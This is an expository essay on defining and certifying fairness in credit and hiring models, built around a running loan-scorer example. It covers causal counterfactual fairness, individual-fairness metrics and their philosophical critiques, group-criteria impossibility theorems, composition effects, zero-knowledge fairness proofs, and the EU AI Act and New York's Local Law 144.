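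Fawkes and colleagues found a case where the data can refute the usual assumptions. Men are about 2.1 times as likely as women to appear in the Adult dataset. The usual models give correct counterfactuals only if each woman would have been about 2.1 times as likely to appear had she been a man. But the dataset includes everyone in the census sample who met certain rules on hours and earnings, so some women were certain to appear, and their probability of appearing as men would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible. The argument assumes that birth sex is close to random in the general population. Fawkes and colleagues don't extend that assumption to race, because the race a child is born to correlates with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood.

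They also prove that if a predictor is counterfactually fair under a model of the usual kind, it gives both groups the same distribution of predictions in the data. The corrected scorer g does this in the loan example. If the model's counterfactuals are wrong, this equality between groups is the only guarantee left. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) compares how fairness measures respond to selection and to errors in labels, and finds that the measure of this equality is the most robust.

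### Whether race and sex are separate causes

The direct-effect and common-cause models disagree about whether a affects the postcode, but both treat a and the postcode as separate things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this assumption for race and sex. They dispute modularity, the requirement that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism that one could alter without altering the others.

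In the 1970s, graduate admissions at Berkeley accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed structural causal models, drew a diagram of the case in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. Pearl treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. To isolate it, one imagines changing the sex on each application form while keeping the department the same.

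Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this treats sex as an inherent trait, like having size 8 feet, that causes social facts outside itself. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. These facts also explain what is distinctively wrong with sex discrimination. Turning people down for their shoe size would be irrational, but it wouldn't draw on a social hierarchy. They propose diagrams that show what makes up a social category, so that people can argue about which ways of acting on it are unfair.

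In the loan example, the argument is that living in certain districts may be part of what it means to belong to a racial group in a segregated city. Asking whether race causes the postcode would then be a little like asking whether being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried. Neither causal model would describe the situation, and the figures of 0.12 and 0 would both be answers to a badly posed question.

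Kusner and colleagues had already considered such doubts and called it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They see an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. They also cite experiments that randomise the names on job applications, which change one aspect of race, the employer's perception of it.

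The appeal to experiments works best for an employer who reads a name and reacts to it. Even there, *Modeling Discrimination* argues that a name, or a degree from Barnard, a women's college, may be part of what constitutes gender, so an auditor can't simply hold the rest of a résumé fixed. The loan scorer receives neither the applicant's name nor their race, so changing how someone perceives the applicant's race would not change the score. The appeal to experiments therefore can't support the complaint about postcodes.

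Treating a change in a as a bundle of interventions can support a causal definition of fairness, but someone has to decide what the bundle includes. If changing a means only changing the postcode index by 0.4, the score changes by 0.12. If it also means raising income by 0.1, the score changes by 0.17. The two officials who disagreed about postcodes could have the same disagreement about what to include in the bundle.

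Courts may also have to deal with these questions. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* notes that many discrimination cases, including the one that ended affirmative action in American university admissions, involve opposing experts in causal inference.

### Two certificates with one name

Recent verification tools also use the term counterfactual fairness, but usually for a simpler property. In NNV3's documentation, *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)* uses it for the attribute-flip test. Tumlin and colleagues write more loosely that predictions must not vary when sensitive attributes change, which fits both that test and the causal definition.

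Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, do the same with PyFair, which searches for what they call counterfactual fairness violations. Like Fairify, PyFair compares two copies of a network whose inputs differ only in the protected features, but it explores the paths through the pair one at a time. If it explores every path under an exact encoding of the network and finds no disagreement, this proves that none exists. Huang and colleagues state that the unprotected features are the same in both copies, so a careful reader can tell which property the proof covers.

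The two definitions differ in when the imagined change happens. Fawkes and colleagues observe that if one asks how a woman would fare if she were a man when she applied, her grades are already fixed and one should flip only the attribute. If one asks how she would fare had she been born male, her grades might differ too. Pearl's own test for employment discrimination, which *Beneath Every Application of Causal Inference to ML Lies a Ridiculously Hard Social Science Problem* (2023) quotes and criticises, is based on what the employer would have done if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. The name is therefore defensible for both properties, but a model can have either one without the other.

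| Scorer | Attribute-flip test | Counterfactual fairness, direct-effect model | Counterfactual fairness, common-cause model |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, which ignores a | 0, pass | 0.12, fail | 0, pass |
| g, which subtracts 0.4a from the postcode index | 0.12, fail | 0, pass | 0.12, fail |

The first and last columns agree because the attribute a affects no other feature in the common-cause model. The attribute-flip test is equivalent to counterfactual fairness under that assumption. A lender who presents an attribute-flip certificate as proof of counterfactual fairness in Kusner's sense therefore assumes that race does not affect where applicants live, what they earn or anything else in their records.

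The same goes for violations. A tool that searched g for attribute flips would quickly find applicants whose scores changed by 0.12. It would report the scorer as unfair, even though the scorer has no violations under the direct-effect model.

The NNV3 documentation also calls individual fairness stronger than counterfactual fairness, because individual fairness lets other features vary slightly. This is true if counterfactual fairness means the attribute-flip test, but not if it is defined by a causal model. The original scorer f satisfies individual fairness at ε = 0.1, with a largest gap of 0.08, yet its score changes by 0.12 in the direct-effect model.

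Existing verifiers could certify the causal definition for simple models like these. Instead of keeping the postcode the same in both copies of the network, the verifier would add the constraint

postcode'' = postcode' + 0.4(a'' − a'),

which is linear and so suits the mixed-integer programs that Benussi and colleagues use. The coefficient 0.4 would then appear in the certificate, where anyone who doubted it could see it.

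## Whether a similarity rule can express fairness

Similarity metrics and causal models both require someone to decide which differences between people matter. Critics of the principle "treat like cases alike" argue that this decision alone determines what counts as fair, so the principle adds nothing.

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating like people alike has no content of its own. No two people are alike in every way, so anyone who applies the principle must use outside values to decide who counts as alike. Once those values are chosen, the principle adds nothing, and Westen thought it caused so much confusion that people should stop using it.

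*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of a later book by Westen, gives the example of a police department with a minimum height for recruits, which fewer women than men meet. The department can say that it treats like cases alike because it also turns away short men, while its critics can say that it treats women unequally. On Westen's analysis, the real question is whether police officers need to be tall, and people can discuss that without using the word "equality". The two officials who disagree about postcodes are in the same position, since both want the lender to treat similar applicants similarly.

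### Contested but not empty

Waldron accepts much of this, but he thinks a deeper idea of equality can help people choose between criteria. His example is Israel's distribution of gas masks during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991. As he describes it, there were too few masks for everyone, and the government gave them to citizens but not to people in the occupied territories. Giving rescue workers priority instead would have given everyone a better chance of help, including those without masks. Giving priority to people without a sealed room would have reduced the largest risks. Waldron argues that equal concern for everyone under the government's control can justify either of these rules, but not priority for citizens. Equal concern doesn't settle which of the other two rules is better. He concludes that the idea is heavily contested but not empty, since it excludes some criteria.

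The same test would exclude some similarity metrics, such as one that a lender designed to protect its existing customers by disadvantaging everyone else. It probably wouldn't settle the dispute about postcodes, because both officials can make arguments that take every applicant's interests into account. One can argue that accurate risk scores keep loans cheap for all, and the other that people in segregated districts, already harmed by segregation, shouldn't be disadvantaged by it again when they apply for a loan.

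Another reply to Westen's objection rests on the form of the Lipschitz condition. The objection is strongest when a standard already determines how to treat each person, because equal treatment of equal people then follows automatically. A similarity metric limits how far one applicant's score may be from another's but leaves open what either score should be. Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, but identifies a different principle that is not, under which the way one person is treated is itself a reason for how to treat another. The Lipschitz condition has this comparative form.

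Westen could answer that the word "similar" is still unnecessary, since a lender could publish a table of the largest permitted difference in score for every pair of applicants. This is true, but it wouldn't matter to a verifier, which uses only the numbers. His objection therefore doesn't affect the proof. It does count against the name "individually fair", because someone who hears a model described that way learns very little until they see the metric.

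### Treating everyone equally badly

A bank that refuses everybody treats similar applicants similarly. Dwork and colleagues proposed that a firm should also minimise its losses, but this rules out refusing everybody only if doing so costs the bank money. Fleisher uses such cases to argue that similar treatment can't be the definition of fairness. In one, a college's admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant, including those who would have done well. In another, the designers of a system for predicting reoffending raise every defendant's risk score by the same amount, for no reason.

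The loan scorer's certificate can remain valid even when every applicant is treated worse. If the lender subtracts 0.2 from every score, the scores run from 0 to 0.8 instead of from 0.2 to 1. The largest gap between similar applicants is still 0.08, so the certificate still holds, but an applicant who had a 50 per cent chance of a loan now has a 30 per cent chance. Philosophers knew of this problem long before machine learning. Waldron repeats William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, which is unjust although he treats everyone the same.

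A defender could say that these cases are wrong in some other way but not unfair. Fleisher replies that a rejected student who complained of unfairness would not be misusing the word. He adds that if fairness permits such treatment, it matters less to anyone who wants to make machine learning more ethical.

One could also try to strengthen the rule by adding an inverse condition, described by Eva (2024) in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, under which two people's scores must differ by at least as much as the people do. The bank that refuses everybody would fail this condition, but cutting every score by 0.2 would not violate it, because the differences between scores stay the same. Together, the two conditions require the difference between any two people's scores to equal the distance between those people, which is often impossible. Take three applicants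 with incomes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and postcode indices of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Under the metric with equal weights, each is 0.1 from the other two, but no three numbers are all 0.1 apart.

### The moral judgments a metric needs

Fleisher also argues that individual fairness is circular as a definition, because one has to know what is fair before writing the metric. He compares two universities. One trains a model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model learns to prefer them, and it predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and less access to preparation, and its model learns to do the same. Each model satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric that takes race into account. Fleisher thinks the two cases are morally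 very different, even for someone with doubts about affirmative action, and nothing in the concept of similarity explains why.

Dwork and colleagues suggested that machine learning could partly automate the construction of a metric. One way would be to find the features that best predict the outcome and count people as similar when they share them. Eva objects that this uses a second predictive algorithm to judge whether the first is fair. If the second algorithm must also satisfy the Lipschitz condition, it needs a metric of its own, and so on without end. Otherwise, the first algorithm is judged by one that nobody has checked. Equally accurate models can also rely on different features and so produce very different metrics, and accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them.

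Poe and El Mestari (2023) conclude in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* that individual fairness is a tool for applying an idea of fairness that someone has already defined. Fleisher would give it a similar role. Once people have made their moral judgments, a metric can combine them, and the Lipschitz condition can find cases that conflict with them. This limited role is a serious objection to individual fairness as a definition, but a much weaker objection to a certificate, as long as the issuer doesn't present the metric as a neutral input.

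### Values without a common scale

Even people who have made their moral judgments may be unable to express them as distances. Fleisher argues that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for trading one off against the other. He adapts a well-known argument about small improvements. In his version, college applicants Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and a score of 1300 on the SAT, an American admissions test. Bridget has volunteered for a charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The argument has four steps.

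1. The admissions committee considers everything it knows and prefers neither candidate.
2. If that meant the candidates were equally good, any small improvement in one of them would decide the matter.
3. Claire retakes the test and scores 1320. She is now a slightly better candidate than before, but the committee can reasonably remain undecided between her and Bridget.
4. So the candidates were not equally good, although neither was better. No scale that gives each candidate a number can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

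Fleisher then applies the argument to distances. Suppose Alice is the ideal student, and Bridget is at distance x from her, Claire at y and the improved Claire at z. He says x = y and x = z, because the committee can't decide in either case, and z < y, because Claire has improved. These three statements contradict each other, so he concludes that no metric exists.

The two equalities are the weak point, because they assume that if the committee can't decide between two candidates, both must be equally far from the ideal. But the argument about small improvements was meant to show that being undecided between two things is different from judging them equal. Without the equalities there is no contradiction, since x could be 0.30 from the ideal, for example, with y at 0.31 and z at 0.29.

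Fleisher could reply that these numbers still put the original Claire further from the ideal than Bridget, a ranking the committee rejects. The argument would then work, but only against a metric that also ranks applicants by merit, which individual fairness doesn't need. It uses the distance between Bridget and Claire, which might be 0.3 both before and after the second test, while the old and new Claire are 0.01 apart. If Bridget has a 50 per cent chance of admission, Claire's must then be between 20 and 80 per cent, which allows either of them to have the better chance.

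The argument does apply to comparisons between distances, though. Suppose Dana has volunteered, like Bridget, but has a test score of 1200. A panel may be unable to say whether Bridget is more like Claire or more like Dana. If Dana's score rises to 1220, she is clearly more like Bridget than before, but the panel may be just as undecided. By the same four steps, no metric can represent the panel's judgments. Ilvento's method for learning a metric depends on this kind of question. Her relaxed version lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to call, but two distances can be hard to compare without being nearly equal.

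For a threshold certificate, the panel only has to decide which pairs are similar enough to compare. It may agree that Bridget is too different from both Claire and Dana to be compared with either, without knowing which of the two differs from her more. Pairs near the threshold remain a problem. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a partial ordering, but an ordering doesn't show how large the differences are, so it puts weaker limits on how differently a model may treat people.

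### Similarity as something to measure

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) compare fairness with the abstract concepts that social scientists measure, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers cannot observe such concepts directly, so they infer them from things they can observe, using assumptions that may be wrong. Some American hospitals, for example, used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care those patients needed. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18 per cent of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

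Social scientists check for such problems by testing whether a measure is reliable and valid. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity. They don't apply the tests to a lender's metric, but others could.

| Test | General question | Question about the loan metric |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree? | Would the panel give the same distances next month? |
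| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Do any distances strike experienced lenders as absurd? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Should job history count? Should postcode? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures? | Does it match a metric that others have already tested? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | Do the distances follow ethnicity more closely than finances explain? |
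| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't use? | Do applicants who are close together have similar savings? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support important hypotheses about the concept? | Do applicants become less similar when one loses a job? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Which people lose access to loans? |

Some of these tests can reveal obvious mistakes. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness and 96 the next year, and it is hard to believe his teaching changed that much. A metric that fluctuated like this would be useless to both officials. Agreement with an established metric is weaker evidence, because the two may share a bias.

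Content validity, by contrast, depends on what people mean by similarity. Jacobs and Wallach call similarity an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different ways that depend on context and may conflict. The official who sees the postcode as a proxy would say that a metric giving it full weight lacks content validity, and the other official would say the same of a metric giving it no weight. Jacobs and Wallach ask people to state which meaning they are using, but not to agree on one before measuring anything. They criticise Dwork and colleagues for writing of a metric "as agreed upon by society", which makes the agreement sound easier than it is.

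### Individuals and groups

Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who disagree about whether to use individual or group fairness disagree about values, in particular about how much each individual's experience should matter. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that both kinds of fairness can express the same moral concerns, and that people really disagree about why groups differ.

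Suppose applicants from group A have lower test scores than applicants from group B. If a college thinks this is due to unjust obstacles, it can require equal admission rates, a group criterion called statistical parity, or it can use individual fairness with an adjusted metric that counts a score of 1500 in group A the same as 1600 in group B. If it thinks the difference is due to personal choices, it can compare individuals by their raw scores, or it can use a group criterion called calibration, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for both groups. Binns says the assumption about society matters more than whether the criterion concerns individuals or groups.

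Dwork and colleagues linked individual fairness to statistical parity by proving that, under any classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, two groups' approval rates can differ by at most the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance, measured by the similarity metric, that the members of one group would have to move to match the other. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some such classifier reaches this limit. Individual fairness therefore guarantees nearly equal rates exactly when the groups are close together under the metric.

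In the causal example, people with a = 0 had postcode indices from 0.4 to 0.6 and people with a = 1 had indices from 0.8 to 1. If both groups have the same incomes and the metric gives both features full weight, the groups are 0.4 apart. The loan scorer's average differs by 0.12 between them. The difference would be the full 0.4 if the scorer used the postcode index as the chance of approval. If the metric gives postcode no weight, the distance is 0 and the averages must be equal.

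This makes Binns's pairing of adjusted metrics with statistical parity exact if the adjustment makes the two groups' score distributions match. If group A's scores are 150 points lower throughout and the college adds only 100, admission rates can still differ. His pairing of raw scores with calibration is looser. A bank that gives everyone the same score satisfies the Lipschitz condition under any metric, but if the groups repay at different rates, that score must be wrong for at least one of them. Two criteria can therefore need separate proofs even when they come from the same view of society.

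Binns also doubts that individual fairness treats people as individuals in the sense some lawyers intend, which requires judging each case on its own facts. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, however much they differ otherwise. He therefore sees individual fairness as a kind of group generalisation with very small groups.

### Group criteria that exclude each other

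Several group fairness criteria conflict, so a tool can meet one and fail another. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, made this clear. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

Suppose a lender refuses applicants it expects to default, and half of group A would default but only a fifth of group B would.

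| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters refused | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The lender refuses the same share of defaulters in each group, and its refusals are correct equally often. But a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. To raise the refusal rate for reliable borrowers in group B to 20 per cent, the lender would have to refuse 16 of them, and then only half of the people it refused in that group would have defaulted.

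Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this is unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group that would default, t the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses, and v the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The share of reliable borrowers whom it refuses is then

t · p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v.

If t and v are the same for both groups but p differs, this share must differ too, unless the lender refuses no defaulters or wrongly refuses no one.

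Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in 2016. Suppose that a risk score is calibrated, so that among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 per cent default in each group. Suppose also that the average score of defaulters is x in both groups and that of reliable borrowers is y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its default rate p, so

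px + (1 − p)y = p.

This can hold for two different values of p only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means that the score predicts every default perfectly.

For real lenders, then, proving that a model meets some of these criteria often also proves that it violates another. A certificate for the first two percentages in the table, together with the default rates, implies that reliable borrowers in group A are wrongly refused more often. Neither a better verifier nor a human lender with the same information can remove that conflict. The publisher of such a certificate could state the violation next to it.

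A lender that refuses everybody satisfies both individual fairness and statistical parity, so the two don't contradict each other in the same way. They conflict when the lender also wants accurate predictions and the similarity metric puts the groups far apart.

Some philosophers have tried to choose between the group criteria. Eva defends base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their actual rates. If a refusal counts as a risk score of 1, the lender in the table meets this criterion, because it refuses 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. Base rate tracking needs no metric for individuals, but it needs trustworthy rates. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests. If the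 police arrest one group more readily, a tool can track the recorded rates perfectly and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

### The case for an explicit metric

A loan officer who decides by instinct also treats some applicants as similar, but doesn't have to say which ones or why. A written metric gives the two officials something specific to dispute, such as how it weighs postcode against income. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that mathematics can hide disputes about values from the people most affected, and that organisations may adopt a system without scrutiny once it is labelled "fair".

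A criterion that doesn't define fairness can still detect wrongs. Fleisher describes a college that examines its majority applicants carefully but picks minority applicants at random to reach the number it needs. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 30 are strong, and the college admits 30 from each. The admission rates are equal, so statistical parity holds. But a strong majority applicant is certain to be admitted, while an equally strong minority applicant has a 30 per cent chance. If the metric puts the two at distance zero, the college violates individual fairness by 0.7.

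Fleisher therefore treats a violation as evidence that a model is unfair, and a pass as evidence that it is fair. Other findings, such as an unexpected gap between groups, can outweigh a pass. Some violations count as evidence under almost any metric that people would defend. For example, Fairify found that a network gave different results to two 89-year-olds whose records differed only in race. Both officials would call these two people similar, whatever they thought about postcodes.

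## From a certified model to a fair decision

A lender's model determines only part of what happens to an applicant. Someone has to record her income before the model can score her, and someone may overrule the score afterwards. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that attributing it to a tool inside such a system is a category error. They describe several traps for researchers who leave out the social setting. The framing trap is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold, and the portability trap is moving a method to a setting that its assumptions don't fit.

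### Before and after the score

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the framing trap with bail hearings. A risk tool might come with a guarantee that racial disparity stays below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds. But judges only sometimes follow the tool's recommendations. When they don't, they in effect shift the thresholds, and if a judge departs from the recommendations more often in some types of case, the guarantee may be worthless.

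A loan officer can undo a certificate in the same way. Under the metric with equal weights, the loan scorer f = 0.2 + 0.5·income + 0.3·postcode index gives similar applicants approval chances that differ by at most 0.08. Two similar applicants with chances of 0.50 and 0.58 reach that gap. Suppose an officer reverses half of the refusals, but only for people whose families she knows. If she knows the second applicant's family but not the first's, his chance rises to 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.79, and the gap grows to 0.29. If she instead reversed half of all refusals, the chances would be 0.75 and 0.79, and the gap would shrink to 0.04.

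The lender could try to include the officer in the guarantee. If an applicant has score s and the officer reverses a refusal with probability r, the applicant ends up without a loan with probability (1 − s)(1 − r). Two applicants' chances of ending up without a loan therefore differ by at most the gap in their scores plus the gap in their reversal rates. To be sure of staying within δ = 0.1, the lender would have to keep the reversal rates of similar applicants within 0.02 of each other. No verifier can prove this about an officer, so the lender would have to monitor her decisions and estimate the rates.

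Measurement can cause a similar problem before the model runs. Suppose the lender counts only half of self-employment income because it is hard to document. Two people in the same postcode each earn £50,000, one from a salary and the other from her own business. Their recorded incomes are 0.5 and 0.25, so their scores differ by 0.125. The certificate doesn't cover them because their records are too far apart. But if each recorded income is wrong by at most m, the scores of two truly similar people can differ by at most 0.08 + m, so errors of up to £2,000 do no harm.

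People who never apply get no score. If one person has a 90 per cent chance of hearing about the loan and an identical person has a 50 per cent chance, and both would score 0.5, their chances of getting a loan are 0.45 and 0.25. The lender's repayment records also leave out everyone it refused or never reached, so they are a poor guide to where to set a cut-off. Cut-offs can also vary between branches. If one branch approves scores from 0.55 and another from 0.6, an applicant who scores 0.58 gets a loan only at the first.

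A change in the population is less of a threat. A certificate that covers every pair in the input domain doesn't depend on how many people of each kind apply, so new applicants can't make it false. They can invalidate results for group criteria, and guarantees for learned metrics that were based on a random sample of pairs. But the metric can still go out of date. If all prices and incomes doubled, the £10,000 that ε allows would buy half as much, and many more applicants would earn over £100,000, the top of the range that the certificate covers.

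The portability trap arises when the lender uses its scorer in a new place. Suppose it developed the scorer in a city where the postcode index mostly reflects flood risk, and both officials agreed to give postcode full weight in the metric. The lender then opens a branch in a segregated city, where the index mostly reflects ethnicity. The formula, the metric and the proof are the same, but the official who objects to proxies would now give postcode zero weight, and the largest gap under the resulting metric is 0.35.

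Selbst and colleagues warn that a system built for one court may not suit another, because local concerns can differ too much. Techniques for adapting a model to new data offer limited help, because they account only for changes in the statistics of features and labels. Selbst and colleagues attribute the problem partly to programmers being trained to value reusable code. A verifier can be reused with any metric that someone can encode, but people still have to choose the metric again in each city.

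### Fair lenders, unfair market

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) asks whether a system built from individually fair parts is itself individually fair. Its running example is online advertising, but it also considers college admissions, where a student mostly needs just one acceptance, and names credit and home loans as similar cases. It calls a system OR-fair if people's chances of at least one acceptance satisfy the Lipschitz condition under the same metric that applies to each part.

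Suppose two applicants at distance 0.1 apply to the same five lenders. Each lender accepts the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2, which is the largest difference the metric allows. If the lenders decide independently, all five refuse the first applicant with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and the second with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. The applicants' chances of at least one loan are therefore 0.41 and 0.67. This gap of 0.26 is more than two and a half times what the metric allows, even though every lender could hold a valid certificate.

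| Lenders | First applicant's chance of a loan | Second applicant's chance of a loan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The gap eventually shrinks because both applicants become almost certain to find a lender. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such violations are possible under any non-trivial metric, even if everyone applies to every lender. They also show that if the existing lenders form an OR-fair system and give everyone at least an even chance of a loan, adding another fair lender that accepts each person with probability at least one half keeps the system OR-fair. This guarantee does not cover people whom most lenders refuse.

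If five lenders each still accept the first applicant with probability 0.1, each must accept the second with probability at most 0.133 to bring the overall gap down to 0.1. A lender can't work out this limit from its own model, because it depends on how many other lenders the applicants approach and how those lenders decide.

The calculation also assumes that the lenders decide independently. If all five bought the same model and used the same random draw, the gap between the applicants' chances of a loan would stay at 0.1, so the system would be fairer by this definition. But anyone refused by one lender would be refused by all five, and both applicants would be worse off because their chances would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

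Components that are each unfair can also combine into a fair system. Suppose two applicants are at distance zero. One lender accepts them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, and another with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Both lenders violate individual fairness, yet each applicant has a 0.6 chance of at least one loan. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately can't safely establish that a system is fair or unfair.

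Parts can interfere with each other even when they do different jobs. Suppose a lender and a baby goods shop compete for one advertising slot on a website, and the shop always outbids the lender. Two visitors are at distance zero for the purpose of the loan, and the lender bids for each with probability 0.5. The shop bids for the first, a new parent, with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2. The new parent sees the loan advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the other visitor sees it with probability 0.4. This gap arises even though the lender treats the two alike and the shop has a good reason to treat them differently. Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one advertiser at random and letting only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each visitor sees the loan advertisement with probability 0.25, but the website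 shows fewer advertisements overall.

Limited funds can also make decisions unfair, even with a fair model. If a lender has money for only 100 loans and handles applications in order of arrival, latecomers have no chance. Shuffling the applications first solves this. But Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair method exists if the lender has to answer each applicant immediately, doesn't know how many will come and must allow for the worst possible order.

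### Certificates for secret models

Lenders often keep their models secret, so an applicant can't run a verifier herself. She also can't tell whether the lender uses the same model for everyone. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with cryptography.

The lender first publishes a commitment, a string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later pass off different weights as the committed ones. For each applicant, the lender returns a decision, a certificate and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows the applicant that the decision and the certificate follow from the committed weights, without revealing those weights. A dishonest lender has a negligible chance of forging this proof.

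FairProof's certificate specifies a distance ε for the applicant. Anyone whose permitted features are within ε of the applicant's gets the same decision, regardless of their protected attributes. The metric is straight-line distance, with weight 1 on every permitted feature and 0 on every protected one.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible applicants into flat-sided regions and is linear within each. The algorithm starts in the applicant's region and works outwards, always taking the nearest unexplored side, until it reaches one where the decision changes. It repeats this for every combination of protected attributes and reports the smallest distance. Proving the exact distance to a side takes a lot of computation, so FairProof uses the distance to the infinite plane that contains the side. This distance is never larger than the exact one, so the certificate remains sound.

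A small ε may mean that a decision was close rather than unfair. Suppose the lender in the running example approves every score of at least 0.6. An applicant with income 0.8 and postcode index 0.9 scores 0.87, and her ε is 0.27/√(0.5² + 0.3²), or about 0.46. An applicant with income 0.5 and postcode index 0.49 scores 0.597, and his ε is about 0.005. The formula ignores the protected attribute, so the two values measure only how far each applicant is from the cut-off.

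FairProof's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Yadav and colleagues produced "fair" and "unfair" networks by varying regularisation, a training technique that discourages overfitting, because earlier research had linked overfitting to unfairness. The "fair" networks had larger values of ε, as expected, but this might only be because their decision boundaries were smoother.

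The networks had at most ten neurons in their hidden layers. On the German credit data, a proof took 1.17 minutes per applicant on average and occupied 43.5 kilobytes. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method doesn't extend to large networks.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing the regions. In its system, PANDA, the model's owner computes upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output outside the cryptographic proof, then proves only that the bounds are valid. For S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid, checking four points is enough to show that a straight line bounds the curve over a whole interval. Proofs for networks with 2.9 million parameters took less than six minutes to generate and at most about 14 seconds to verify.

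Those large networks recognised handwritten digits, and the proofs concerned robustness. Zhong and colleagues ran only one fairness test, on a ten-neuron network from FairProof. The proof took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof needed. Their experiments used simpler protocols that don't guarantee secrecy, and they expect full secrecy to slow the prover by a small constant factor. The proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues tested, but did not prove, how well the proofs carry over to the original network.

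*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) reports a proof, produced in 343 seconds, for a model with 47 million parameters. Zhong and colleagues classify the property it proves as global fairness based on aggregate statistics, so the larger model doesn't mean that FairZK is better at the same task.

Each of these systems proves to an outsider that the committed model has the stated property, but none checks whether that property suits lending. A lender can choose a metric that gives race zero weight and postcode full weight, and still produce a valid proof. The outsider can object to the metric, which is public, but can't test the model under a different one unless the lender cooperates. She also can't work backwards from the model's weights to see which differences it treats as equivalent, as Yeom and Fredrikson did for linear models. The proof also covers only the model's decision, which a loan officer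 may reverse.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. The 2024 text requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It also requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output, even though an override can undo the certified guarantee. The text does not specify a similarity metric, threshold or group statistic.

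These duties don't apply yet. After amendments in 2026, the rules for such systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly bought time. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised European technical standards. The first of these, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. If a later standard specifies a fairness measure, a technical committee will have made a choice that the legislators left open.

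New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, specifies a measure for automated hiring tools. An independent auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and ethnic category, then divides it by the highest category's rate. The employer must publish these impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum. If a tool used only postcodes and selected 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another, it would pass the attribute-flip test with an impact ratio of 0.11. The ratio depends on who applied, so a certificate for all possible pairs can't replace the audit.

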